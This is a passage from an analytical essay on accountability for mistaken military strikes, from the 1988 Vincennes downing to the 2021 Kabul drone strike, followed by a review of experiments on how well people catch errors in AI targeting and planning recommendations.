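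Two false reports led Rogers to this belief, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air* (1988), which reconstructs the events from the ship's data tapes. The first came from an operator who picked up a military transponder code and attributed it to the Airbus. Transponders send these codes in reply to an electronic query, and he had left his device querying the airport for almost 90 seconds after selecting the plane at takeoff, so the code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground. The second came from another operator, who repeatedly said the plane was descending, although the ship's system showed it climbing the whole time. The investigators never determined why. Their medical advisers suspected that he was so sure the plane was an F-14 that he unconsciously fitted the data to that belief.

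Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing of the aircraft and deciding to fire, and he spent most of that time on the gunboats. The crew still sent radio warnings, which went unanswered, and Rogers held his fire at 20 miles although he had permission to shoot. According to *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a history by the director of the Navy's historical command, a sailor also checked the published schedule for the flight but missed it, partly because the room was dark, the time zones differed and the plane was late.

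Rogers's air-warfare adviser could have caught the mistake in a few seconds by checking the altitude on the console in front of him, but he passed on the report of a descent without looking. He testified that he had worked with the operators and had no reason to doubt them. The admiral who agreed to the engagement by radio couldn't have caught the mistake, because he had no usable live data link and relied on reports from the Vincennes. Three other sailors supported the report of a descent, but the U.S. Department of Defense couldn't establish whether they had reached that conclusion independently. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, had worked out that the plane was an airliner. Cox writes that the captain kept this to himself because he assumed that Aegis gave the Vincennes a better picture than his own.

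The system's data were accurate, and the investigating officer thought that a captain who relied on nothing else might not have fired. The errors arose as information passed from the screens to the captain, so this isn't a simple case of automation bias. The equipment also contributed, because the large displays that Rogers watched couldn't show altitude in real time.

Senior officers then disagreed about whether the errors had mattered. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that without the F-14 label the plane would still have been an "unidentified assumed hostile" contact, and that the crew would probably have acted the same way. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. If Crowe was right, much of the problem lay in the guidance under which ships labelled every track that originated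 in Iran as an assumed enemy. That default is roughly the reverse of a presumption of civilian status, and Crist ordered the guidance corrected.

The investigating officer recommended no discipline. Crist disagreed and issued a mild administrative censure to one officer, but Crowe advised against it and the defense secretary had it withdrawn. Rogers later received the Legion of Merit, a military decoration. In 1996 the United States settled Iran's case at the International Court of Justice, and the *Settlement Agreement* set aside $61.8 million for the heirs of 248 Iranian victims, about $249,000 for each death.

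The Patriot shootings of 2003 are a better example of automation bias. Patriot is an American air-defense system whose main task during the invasion of Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles. In the early hours of 23 March, a Patriot crew in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning to base, killing both airmen. The computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) found that the computer's criteria for identifying these missiles covered types from all over the world rather than only those Iraq was known to have, so a jet beginning its descent could match them.

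The battery's crew queried the Tornado's transponder. It didn't answer, most likely because of a power failure that the airmen couldn't see in the cockpit. Nobody had loaded the codes for a second kind of query, and the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew had about a minute. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed, but they had been trained to engage early and trust the system. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that American investigators found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed the rules of engagement.

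On 2 April two Patriot batteries mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile and shot it down, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that this time the soldiers had broken standard launch procedures, but the public summary gave no details. The military took more than 20 months to release the findings and decided not to discipline anyone. Ricks (2004) quotes the announcement in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*.

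The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and that Patriot crews engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles. Two shootings in 41,000 sorties is an error rate of about 0.005 percent. But if those nine missiles were the only other targets, two of the eleven targets that Patriot crews fired at, or 18 percent, were friendly aircraft. As with the invented classifier, errors that are rare among everything the system scans can still be a large share of its alarms. The board found that the system ran largely automatically and recommended giving operators more oversight and control.

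The problem has persisted with more modern equipment. In December 2024, USS Gettysburg, a cruiser of the same class as the Vincennes, shot down an American F/A-18 returning to its carrier (The War Zone, *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*). The Navy published its findings almost a year later.

### Supplied target data

American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade on 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, and killed three Chinese citizens. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had meant to propose the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms-procurement agency. Nobody had to decide within a minute, because a target folder labelled "Belgrade Warehouse 1" circulated for approval in the days before the attack. President Clinton approved the strike in that form, according to doc.surf's encyclopedia article *United States bombing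 of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade*. FAIR's *New York Times Reports on Embassy Bombing Investigation* relays the New York Times' finding that the proposal came from a small CIA office with no experience of targeting or of the Balkans.

ICTY's *Final Report to the Prosecutor*, written by the committee that reviewed the campaign, sets out the American explanation. Officials had used a badly flawed method to locate the agency's building, and the databases they used to verify targets didn't contain the embassy's correct location. Reviewers missed both errors because they compared the folder with records that had the same gap. Nobody consulted a person who might have known the building, although anyone who had visited the embassy could have corrected the mistake.

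The committee concluded that the aircrew was not responsible for having the wrong target. It also concluded that senior leaders should not be held criminally responsible, because officials of another agency had given them wrong information. In June 2000 the prosecutor, Carla Del Ponte, decided not to open a criminal investigation into any part of the campaign, according to the ICTY's *Prosecutor's Report on the Nato Bombing Campaign* (2000).

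The committee's conclusion is the closest thing to an official ruling on an approver who receives bad target data, and it favors the approver. It carries less weight than a judgment because the committee advised a prosecutor, heard no defendants, and assumed that NATO governments had explained themselves honestly. Its reasoning also depends on the wrong information coming from outside the chain of command. A colonel who approved a strike could rely on it fairly safely if an intelligence agency ran the software and vouched for it. It would help much less if the colonel's own headquarters had bought the software and never tested it, because the committee also said that commanders must set up an effective system for gathering intelligence on targets.

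The United States apologized for bombing the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and agreed to pay $28 million for the building and $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six managers. The penalties went to the people who supplied the target, and nobody who approved or carried out the strike lost a job. This is the opposite of a "moral crumple zone", in which the blame falls on a human operator who had little control over the system.

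### Approvers before the courts

In the early hours of 4 September 2009, Colonel Georg Klein, the German commander at Kunduz in northern Afghanistan, ordered American jets to bomb two fuel tankers. Taliban fighters had hijacked the tankers, which then got stuck on a sandbank in the river, and people from nearby villages had gathered there. The bombs killed or injured more than 100 people, most of them civilians, according to *ECtHR Grand Chamber heard Kunduz airstrike case* by the Berlin human rights organization ECCHR.

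Klein had several hours between the first report of the tankers and the strike. He had thermal video from the aircraft, which showed that people were present but not who they were, and an Afghan informant whom his staff could reach by phone. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Hanan v. Germany* (2021) records that they called the informant at least seven times and that he kept telling them only insurgents were at the tankers. All the calls went to the same man, so they showed little more than that his account was consistent. The American pilots offered to fly low over the site first, which might have scattered the crowd, but Klein declined.

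Germany's federal prosecutor closed the criminal case in April 2010. The prosecutor concluded that Klein had been convinced he was attacking insurgents and so lacked the intent that a war crime requires. Abdul Hanan, a villager whose two young sons had died, challenged that decision and lost in the Düsseldorf appeal court and then in the Federal Constitutional Court. A separate claim for damages failed in the Federal Court of Justice in 2016. Germany had by then paid $5,000 for each of about 100 dead and seriously injured people, without accepting liability. Klein faced no disciplinary penalty and later became a general.

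Hanan then took Germany to the European Court of Human Rights. In February 2021 the Grand Chamber, whose judgments are final, held unanimously that Germany hadn't violated the right to life. The judges assessed Germany's investigation and didn't decide whether the strike was lawful. Hanan did win one point that matters to other families. The court held that Germany owed him an effective investigation even though the strike took place in Afghanistan, because Germany had kept exclusive jurisdiction over its troops' crimes.

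The investigation passed largely because of the records. The prosecutor had audio of the radio traffic between Klein's command post and the pilots, and the thermal images from the jets. The authorities had secured both soon after the strike, so Klein's account of what he had believed didn't rest on his word alone. (ECCHR takes a much harsher view, and accuses the German government and military of repeatedly putting their own interests ahead of prosecuting those responsible.)

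A Dutch case went the other way because records were missing. On the night of 16 June 2007, during a three-day battle with the Taliban at Chora in southern Afghanistan, Dutch forces bombed a *quala*, a walled compound that housed several related families. *No appeal against judgment concerning bombing of Chora June 2007*, by the claimants' lawyers, Prakken d'Oliveira, reports at least 15 dead and five injured. Survivors and relatives sued the Dutch state rather than any officer, and the state didn't dispute that the bombing was its own act, according to the ICRC's translation of the judgment.

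The dispute concerned distinction, specifically whether the compound was a military objective at the time, or whether the Dutch could regard it as one. On 23 November 2022 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the state hadn't substantiated this concretely enough and that the bombing was unlawful. According to Airwars' *The Bombing of Quala 4131* (2024), the Ministry of Defence said that vital evidence must have been lost or destroyed, while the claimants' lawyers argued that it had probably never existed. The judgment didn't depend on which side was right about this. *Dutch Judgment on IHL Compliance in Chora District, Afghanistan* (Zwanenburg, 2022) calls the case unusual.

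The state announced that it wouldn't appeal, so the judgment became final. The relatives had waited more than 15 years for it, and the amount of compensation still had to be set.

A missing record tends to help the officer in a criminal case, because the prosecution has to prove what the officer knew. In the civil case at The Hague, it helped the families, because the state had to explain why it chose that compound. In the invented strike on the workshop, the cousin's family couldn't find out which precaution the army had skipped. A court that followed the Chora judgment would instead ask the army for its reasons for bombing that man, and the army would have to support a reason such as "the software scored him at 87." But the Chora judgment is only one district court's ruling under Dutch civil law, and the relatives of people killed in the Kunduz strike lost their damages claim in Germany.

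### Internal discipline

On 3 October 2015 an American gunship fired on a hospital in Kunduz run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, or Doctors Without Borders), killing 42 people. The crew was supposed to attack a Taliban-held building about 400 meters away, according to U.S. Central Command's *CENTCOM releases investigation into airstrike on Doctors Without Borders trauma center* (2016). The coordinates they received led their sensors to an open field, so they searched for a building that fitted a spoken description and chose the hospital. The hospital was on the military's no-strike list, but the crew had taken off early without the list. They gave headquarters the hospital's coordinates before firing, but nobody there matched them to the list.

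The attack lasted about half an hour, and MSF staff telephoned the military during it to report what was happening. The military therefore failed to cancel the attack as well as to verify the target. In a statement quoted by Courthouse News, MSF's president, Meinie Nicolai, called it incomprehensible that nobody had stopped the attack.

In the Afghan hospital strike, the Pentagon found "human errors, compounded by process and equipment failures" (KUER, 2016). It also found that some personnel had failed to comply with the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict, but had not committed a war crime, because none of them knew the building was a hospital (DW, *US military*, 2016). Commanders disciplined 16 people with measures that included suspension, removal from command, letters of reprimand and retraining, but court-martialled none. The Pentagon turned down calls for an independent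 inquiry (Eckel, *Pentagon says Afghan hospital strike not a war crime*, 2016). The United States made condolence payments to more than 170 individuals and families and approved $5.7 million toward rebuilding.

Six years later, the same armed forces made a similar mistake, though they had more time to observe the target. On 29 August 2021, three days after a bombing at Kabul airport killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans, drone operators followed a white car through Kabul for some eight hours, believing the driver was preparing another attack. According to the ACLU, a missile killed the driver, Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organization, and nine members of his family, seven of them children.

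Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and blamed confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. Each stop Ahmadi made looked suspicious to people who already thought he was a bomber, so eight hours of watching him strengthened their mistaken belief. Said also reported that video showed a child near the car about two minutes before the launch, though the team hadn't noticed the child at the time.

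Said found no violation of the law of war and attributed the deaths to "an aggregate process breakdown, in which many people are involved" (Roll Call, *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike*, 2021). He left discipline to commanders, telling reporters that it was "commander business" (Air Force Times, *Watchdog finds no misconduct in mistaken Afghan airstrike*). Two senior commanders then recommended changes to procedures but no discipline, and the defense secretary approved their recommendations (Baldor, *No troops disciplined in US strike killing Afghan civilians*, 2021). The Pentagon had offered the family a condolence payment that October.

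Broken rules have not consistently led to discipline. Investigators found broken rules in the Kunduz strike but none in the Kabul strike, and discipline in those cases followed the broken rules rather than the number of deaths. But the soldiers who shot down Lieutenant White had also broken procedures, and nobody punished them.

### Outcomes compared

| Case | What the people deciding believed | Official finding | Individuals | Payment by the state |
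|---|---|---|---|---|
| USS Vincennes, 1988 | An airliner was a diving fighter | Captain acted prudently | One censure, withdrawn | $61.8 million for 248 victims, by settlement |
| Patriot and Tornado, 2003 | A jet was a missile | Rules followed, no negligence | None | Outside the inquiry's scope |
| Patriot and F/A-18, 2003 | A jet was a missile | Launch procedures broken | None | Outside the inquiry's scope |
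| Chinese embassy, 1999 | An embassy was an arms agency | No criminal investigation | One CIA officer dismissed, six managers reprimanded | $32.5 million, by agreement |
| Kunduz tankers, 2009 | A crowd was all insurgents | No intent, so no crime | None | $5,000 per victim, voluntary |
| Chora, 2007 | A family compound was a military objective | Unlawful, because the state couldn't justify the target | None on trial | Ordered by a court, amount left open |
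| Kunduz hospital, 2015 | A hospital was a Taliban position | Law of armed conflict broken, but no war crime | 16 disciplined, none court-martialled | Condolence payments and $5.7 million for rebuilding |
| Kabul, 2021 | An aid worker was a bomber | No violation of law | None | Condolence payment offered |

None of the eight cases led to a criminal conviction. Two led to lasting discipline, which in the embassy case was imposed on the people who had proposed the target. In nearly every case, investigators accepted that the people involved had believed what they were told, as one would expect given the law on honest mistakes.

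States paid compensation much more often than they punished anyone. They paid in four cases, a Dutch court ordered payment in the Chora case, and the United States offered it in the Kabul case. Only the Chora payment followed from a judgment that the strike was unlawful. The amounts had little to do with how careless anyone had been. The payment per death was about 50 times higher for Flight 655 than for the Kunduz tankers, although the crew of the Vincennes had less than four minutes to decide and Klein had hours. Iran had a case pending at the International Court of Justice and China was a major power whose embassy had been bombed, while the Afghan villagers had no government pressing a claim for them.

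Lack of time explains only some of these errors. A longer decision window would probably have saved the Tornado and might have saved the Airbus. But Klein's staff, the reviewers in the embassy case and the team in Kabul all had hours or days, which they used to recheck the same informant, databases and video. The most useful missing step was usually quick, such as looking at an altitude readout, comparing coordinates with a no-strike list, or asking someone who knew the building.

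### What a force's own inquiry leaves out

American officers wrote most of these findings about other American officers. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who investigated the Vincennes, was on the staff of Central Command, which was responsible for operations in the Gulf. Crowe, who reviewed Fogarty's report, had told the press that the plane was diving and outside its air corridor. To his credit, Fogarty publicly corrected his superior, finding that the plane had been climbing inside the corridor. The Los Angeles Times reported this at the time in *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

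The published report did not say that the Vincennes had entered Iranian territorial waters in pursuit of the gunboats, against standing orders. Officials removed this from the public version, Cox writes, and the Pentagon acknowledged it only in 1992, after journalists had reported it. The chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee then asked whether the official account had misled Congress (Los Angeles Times' *Inquiry Into U.S. Account of Iran Jet Downing Sought* (1992)). Crowe excused Captain Rogers's decision largely because Rogers had so little time during a gunfight. But if Rogers had brought on the gunfight by chasing the boats, as some other captains believed, he was partly responsible for the shortage of time.

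Secrecy also limits what the public can learn from the other inquiries. Said's report on Kabul is classified, and the public received a fact sheet and a press conference. He interviewed 29 people under oath, 22 of them directly involved, according to Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021). Without the report, outsiders can't check whether "aggregate process breakdown" refers to many small errors or a few large ones by people it would be embarrassing to name. The complete Defense Science Board report on Patriot is also classified.

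Investigators also depend on participants' memories, which can be badly wrong, as the Vincennes case shows. After the shooting, the crew reported that they had destroyed an F-14 at 7,800 feet and descending. One crew member remembered that altitude, but the tapes show that the plane passed through it 33 seconds after the missile hit, while falling into the sea. Everybody in the room seems to have been sincere. If the ship's systems hadn't recorded the sensor data and every button the operators pressed, the official history might still describe a descending aircraft. An inquiry into an AI-assisted strike would need equivalent records of which version of the file the approver saw, what the approver opened, and how long it stayed open.

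These inquiries examined failures, and none counted how often the same people, using the same equipment and procedures, had received a wrong identification and caught it. The Patriot figures come closest, but they count aircraft rather than decisions. The cases therefore can't show the detection rate, which is the share of a system's false positives that human reviewers catch. An army would need that rate before claiming that human approval makes its strikes safer.

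## Experiments and surveys on people who check machine recommendations

Experiments can measure how often people catch a machine's errors, a rate that inquiries into mistaken strikes leave unknown, because the researchers know the right answer and control how often the machine gets it wrong. In the usual design, a participant first decides alone, for instance whether an aircraft in a picture is friendly or hostile. The participant then sees the machine's answer, which is sometimes deliberately wrong, and may change the decision. Researchers measure automation bias by counting how often people switch from a right answer to the machine's wrong one. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's good advice in favor of one's own judgment.

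Following bad advice is an error of commission. An error of omission is overlooking a problem because the machine raised no alert, as an approver might if a workshop had become a clinic and the software hadn't flagged the change. This design doesn't measure errors of omission, because participants can change their answer only after the machine has given one.

The number of wrong switches also understates how many errors get through. Suppose someone judges 100 pictures alone and gets 80 right, then sees wrong advice on all 100 and switches to it on 10 of the 80. The rate of wrong switches is 10 percent, but 30 pictures end up wrong, because the machine's advice also matched the person's 20 original mistakes. The detection rate is therefore 70 percent, not 90 percent.

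### Military experiments since 2025

In *What is Human in Judgment* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin used this design with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets learned to tell their own side's aircraft from an enemy's by the wing taper, wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, each cadet judged ten pictures under a limit of 7 or 10 seconds, with some features partly or fully hidden. In most rounds an AI algorithm or a human analyst then gave advice, which was right or wrong at random. The comparison group was 702 members of the public aged 25 or younger, from nine countries and with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022.

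When the AI gave wrong advice in the easier rounds, cadets switched to it about 8 percent of the time and the public about 18 percent, after adjustment for differences such as skill and knowledge of AI. The paper also gives figures of 3.9 and 9.0 percent, which are wrong switches as a share of all the easier AI rounds, including those with right advice. The cadets caught fewer than 92 percent of the AI's errors, because they had sometimes made the same mistake on their own. They were right in 77 percent of the practice rounds. If their first answers in the timed rounds were right equally often, they caught about 69 percent of the AI's errors.

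Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI explain the cadets' better results. That is plausible, but the experiment can't establish it because participants were not randomly assigned to attend West Point. The public also scored only 52 percent in practice, about what guessing between two answers would produce, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The adjusted comparison accounts for practice scores, but five practice rounds give only a rough measure of skill.

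The paper reports algorithm aversion in about 45 percent of the easier AI rounds for both groups. This figure probably overstates how often people rejected good advice, because it appears to include people whose first answer was already right.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, describes a larger study, with two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real targeting system. Its abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. Shereshevsky's *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) adds that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers, and that the team found no evidence of automation bias.

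This study is the best evidence so far against the assumption that soldiers defer to a machine because it is a machine. But it compares how often people approved strikes, and a lower approval rate for AI-proposed strikes doesn't show that people caught the bad ones. A reviewer who rejects one proposal in five at random looks cautious but still approves, on average, 80 percent of the bad strikes. Shereshevsky describes the work as a single study with clear limitations.

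In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues asked 81 trainee officers in Australia to act as gunners protecting a patrol. Each watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds and decided whether to shoot a person who appeared. Some clips had labels like those of object-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong. Neither right nor wrong labels significantly changed how often the trainees made the right decision. The researchers had warned them that the labels could be wrong, and the trainees could usually see what the person was holding. With only 81 participants, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect.

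Advice can also change how people weigh lives. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, had 62 US military cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human adviser, then gave them a dilemma about sacrificing soldiers or civilians. After the adviser recommended minimizing total deaths, which meant sacrificing more civilians, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 with a human. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed again. Every cadet received advice, so some might have changed their answers because they were asked again. Still, about half the cadets revised their choice after one written recommendation, which suggests that software that recommends a strike could influence how the approver judges proportionality as well as the facts.

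### AI-generated attack plans

The US Air Force has tested AI on a different task, planning the use of aircraft and weapons, in trials called DASH. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that in DASH-2, human staff wrote three plans in about 16 minutes, while AI tools wrote ten in about eight seconds. Major General Robert Claude, who works on the program, told reporters that some of the AI's plans would not have worked. The errors were subtle, such as failing to consider which sensor suited the weather. The Department of Defense nevertheless described the software's accuracy as on par with human performance, and said that in one case a single adjustment to the algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90 percent.

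DASH-3, in autumn 2025, tested tools from six companies and produced a much bigger gap. The U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that 97 percent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 percent of the human staff's. The AI took less than a minute and the humans about 19 minutes. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the program, gave reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organizers deliberately gave the staff unfamiliar problems under stress, and the company behind the best tool had reformatted the briefing material so that its software could read it.

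The published results of these trials compare the plans but don't show how many bad ones a human reviewer would have caught. In DASH-2, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. Reading 6,000 plans at one minute each would take 100 hours. If 70 percent were valid, 1,800 would be bad, and if 97 percent were valid, 180 would be. Staff would read only the few that the software ranked highest, so its ranking would largely determine which plans anyone checked.

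### Earlier findings and the role of independent evidence

Researchers noticed automation bias in targeting about two decades ago, when the engineer Mary Cummings was working on displays for controllers who redirect the US Navy's Tomahawk missiles in flight. A test of a simple decision aid for choosing new targets showed signs of this bias, and more automation didn't necessarily improve the controllers' performance.

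The public sample in the West Point comparison comes from a larger experiment by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), in which 9,000 adults in nine countries did the aircraft task. People with the least background in AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect leveled off among people who knew more. Only 25 of the 9,000 answered both factual questions about AI correctly, so the data are weak evidence about experts.

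Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found much stronger deference. Participants in a simulation had the difficult task of telling enemy combatants from civilians, and a robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, they usually reversed both their identifications and their decisions about whether to kill. Making the robot more human-like increased trust only modestly.

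These results conflict less than they appear to, because the participants differed in how much they could check for themselves. The Australian trainees could see whether a man held a rifle or a camera, and the cadets in the easier rounds could compare the aircraft with a guide. Holbrook's participants had little to check the robot's assessment against. The colonel who sees a score, two SIM card changes and a few minutes of footage is closer to the position of Holbrook's participants, because nothing on the screen shows whether the man fires rockets. This explanation is an inference from separate experiments with different participants, and nobody has tested it directly on approvers.

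Experts can also lose confidence in evidence they know how to read. *Augmentation or erosion*, a medical review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table gives the results and shows how the same detection rates would change the list of 27,000 fighters and 22,700 civilians in the earlier classifier example.

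| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Civilians left on the invented list | Share of that list who are fighters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 18,205 | 60% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 17,070 | 61% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 12,372 | 69% |

The last two columns assume that reviewers never reject a fighter. The figures are based on mammogram readings, so they don't predict how well people would check strike recommendations. But they give reason to doubt that expertise alone would produce the 87 percent detection rate that the hypothetical army needed for nine out of ten flags to be right.

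A more accurate machine can make the human check weaker. A review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Suppose a system wrongly flags 10 people in every 100 and reviewers catch 70 percent of those errors, leaving three. Engineers then cut the system's errors to four. If reviewers had stayed as alert as before, 1.2 errors would remain, but if they relax and catch only 40 percent, 2.4 remain. That is still fewer than three, but only one-third of the reduction that was possible.

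### Attempts to improve the check

Training probably helps, though the West Point results only compare different groups. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* recommends qualification standards for people who use these systems, but it also notes, based on a study of Airbus and Boeing cockpits, that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots.

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, a general warning did little to stop people from following an AI's wrong advice. Participants sorted images by whether they contained more dark or light cells. On the images that a simulated AI got wrong, people made errors 4 percent of the time without its advice, 35 percent with it, and 32 percent with the advice and a warning that the AI could err. The warning helped more in a later phase that tested whether people had absorbed the AI's mistake, cutting errors on the same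 kind of image from 24 to 15 percent. An army should therefore expect little from putting "verify all recommendations" at the top of the screen.

Explaining machine recommendations has had mixed results. In the Israeli experiments, more detailed information removed the difference in approval between AI and human intelligence and, according to the abstract, led people to evaluate it more thoughtfully. The extra detail therefore made people more willing to accept the machine's proposals, which is an improvement only if the proposals are good. A monograph from the National Intelligence University (2023) found that experienced professionals were more accurate with AI agents that gave more explainable recommendations, although they engaged only grudgingly with the more sophisticated agents. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that the best designs make users verify the output independently,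 and that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust.

Telling people how far to trust the advice changes their behavior. West Point cadets switched in 8.5 percent of rounds when told the adviser had undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6 percent when told testing was still under way. Kahn and colleagues regard this as well-calibrated trust. It was sensible given what the cadets were told, but the "extensively tested" adviser was wrong as often as the other one, because the researchers assigned right and wrong answers at random. Unless someone has checked that a confidence label is accurate for the place and people in question, it mainly affects which errors reviewers accept and doesn't make them better at reviewing.

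Another remedy is to make the reviewer decide before seeing the machine's answer. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* cites preliminary evidence that this reduces over-reliance. In the paper's own face-matching experiments, wrong AI predictions sharply reduced accuracy. The remedy would be easy to try in targeting. The analyst would classify the man from the raw file and record an answer before seeing the 87. However, the West Point cadets decided first and still followed some wrong advice. In real procedures, the machine's nomination is usually the first thing a reviewer sees, so experiments of this kind may understate how much real reviewers over-rely on it.

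The West Point and Australian experiments did not test a forced delay or a second reviewer. A team watched an innocent driver for eight hours before the Kabul strike, so there is reason to doubt that extra time is enough when people keep looking at the same evidence. A second reviewer who works from the same file would probably add little, like the later readers of the folder in the invented strike, and might add even less after seeing the first reviewer's approval.

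### Trust and blame

Officers' stated attitudes are cautious. Lushenko (2024), in *Trust but verify*, reported that US service members generally questioned the merits of working with AI in a hypothetical war against a major rival. In October 2023, Lushenko surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges with a conjoint experiment, which varies several features of an imaginary system at once to see which affect people's answers. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, found that officers trusted AI more when it served non-lethal purposes, was more precise, left some control to humans and was subject to international oversight. The survey was about strategic decisions, though Lushenko thinks similar considerations apply at lower levels.

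People's stated views of AI are a poor guide to how well they check it. The West Point cadets were more doubtful than the public that AI is more accurate than humans, and they also followed wrong advice less often. But within the adjusted comparison, beliefs about AI didn't significantly predict who followed wrong advice. So a survey showing that officers distrust AI doesn't establish that they will catch its mistakes.

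Americans seem to blame a drone operator less for a mistake that kills civilians when the machine is more autonomous. *The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) reports this result from three survey experiments on a representative sample, which varied how much a system did by itself. This is some evidence against the "moral crumple zone", at least for highly autonomous systems. It is less reassuring for the colonel, who approves each strike personally and so is near the end of the scale where operators are blamed more. The result also doesn't show where the rest of the blame goes, and public opinion doesn't decide whether an approver is legally liable.

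### From volunteers to trained staff at war

Laboratory results could exaggerate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that didn't. Five of the nine used paid online workers, who often try to finish quickly, on tasks they had no stake in and knew nothing about. The evidence was much weaker when experts did a task from their own job, although the radiologists showed the bias too. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, reports that about a third of the studies it examined only simulated the AI.

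War could also make the problem worse. An analyst may have been awake for 20 hours, with a commander waiting for targets and 79 other names to review, while each cadet made ten judgments for course credit. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, an experiment on detecting undersea threats, found that fatigue made people more confident in their false alarms. It also found that the software's cues gave no benefit when participants were alert. Analysts at war also lack the feedback that cadets had during practice. Nobody reliably tells them promptly whether the last man they judged was a civilian, so they could approve bad targets for months without learning to be more suspicious.

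Tests of individuals also leave out the influence of the organization. Kahn and colleagues point out that if standing procedures tell staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies, the fault lies with senior decision-makers, not with an individual's automation bias. A volunteer loses nothing by overruling the machine, but an analyst might have to write a justification for every rejection and none for an approval. A careful experiment on the analyst's judgment wouldn't reveal the effect of that requirement.

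### Weak checks and feasible precautions

The law requires an army to do everything feasible to verify a target but doesn't specify a detection rate, so a check isn't unlawful just because it misses errors. But suppose an army tests its analysts and finds that they catch half of the software's false positives when they see its score first, and two-thirds when they classify the person before seeing the score. If the second procedure takes five more minutes and there is no urgency, the army would struggle to explain why it kept the first. Continuing to rely on the weaker check could then fall short of feasible precautions, even if a human approved every strike.

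The position is less clear for an army that has run no such test. Jessica Dorsey and Marta Bo, in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, warn that cognitive bias, system error and speed can distort human oversight, so a commander can hardly call the problem unforeseeable. Yet the experiments disagree too much for a court to infer that a particular unit's approvers were bad at checking. They support a narrower duty to find out how well the unit's own reviewers perform with its own software. The army could do this in exercises by inserting files of known civilians among the nominations and counting how many the reviewers catch. Wolf argues that some precautions must lie outside the human operator. If the reviewers did poorly, the army would have a reason to use such precautions, for instance by raising the threshold at which the software proposes anyone.

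The main counterargument is that people without AI also make mistakes, and there is good evidence that they do. Fewer than half of the human plans in DASH-3 were valid. In the Australian experiment, the trainees did much worse when the person held a camera than when he held a rifle, so they often shot someone they should have spared. Converted to probabilities, the estimates for the clearer footage imply correct decisions about 93 percent of the time with the rifle and 29 percent with the camera. People can also be casual about uncertainty. *What I don't know can hurt you*, by Danielson, Conway and Vonasch, reports five experiments with 2,204 participants on whether a pilot should bomb a dangerous enemy if a bystander would also die. Few endorsed the bombing when the bystander was an innocent civilian, but more than twice as many did when they didn't know who the bystander was. The law requires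 nearly the opposite, because it presumes that a person whose status is in doubt is a civilian.

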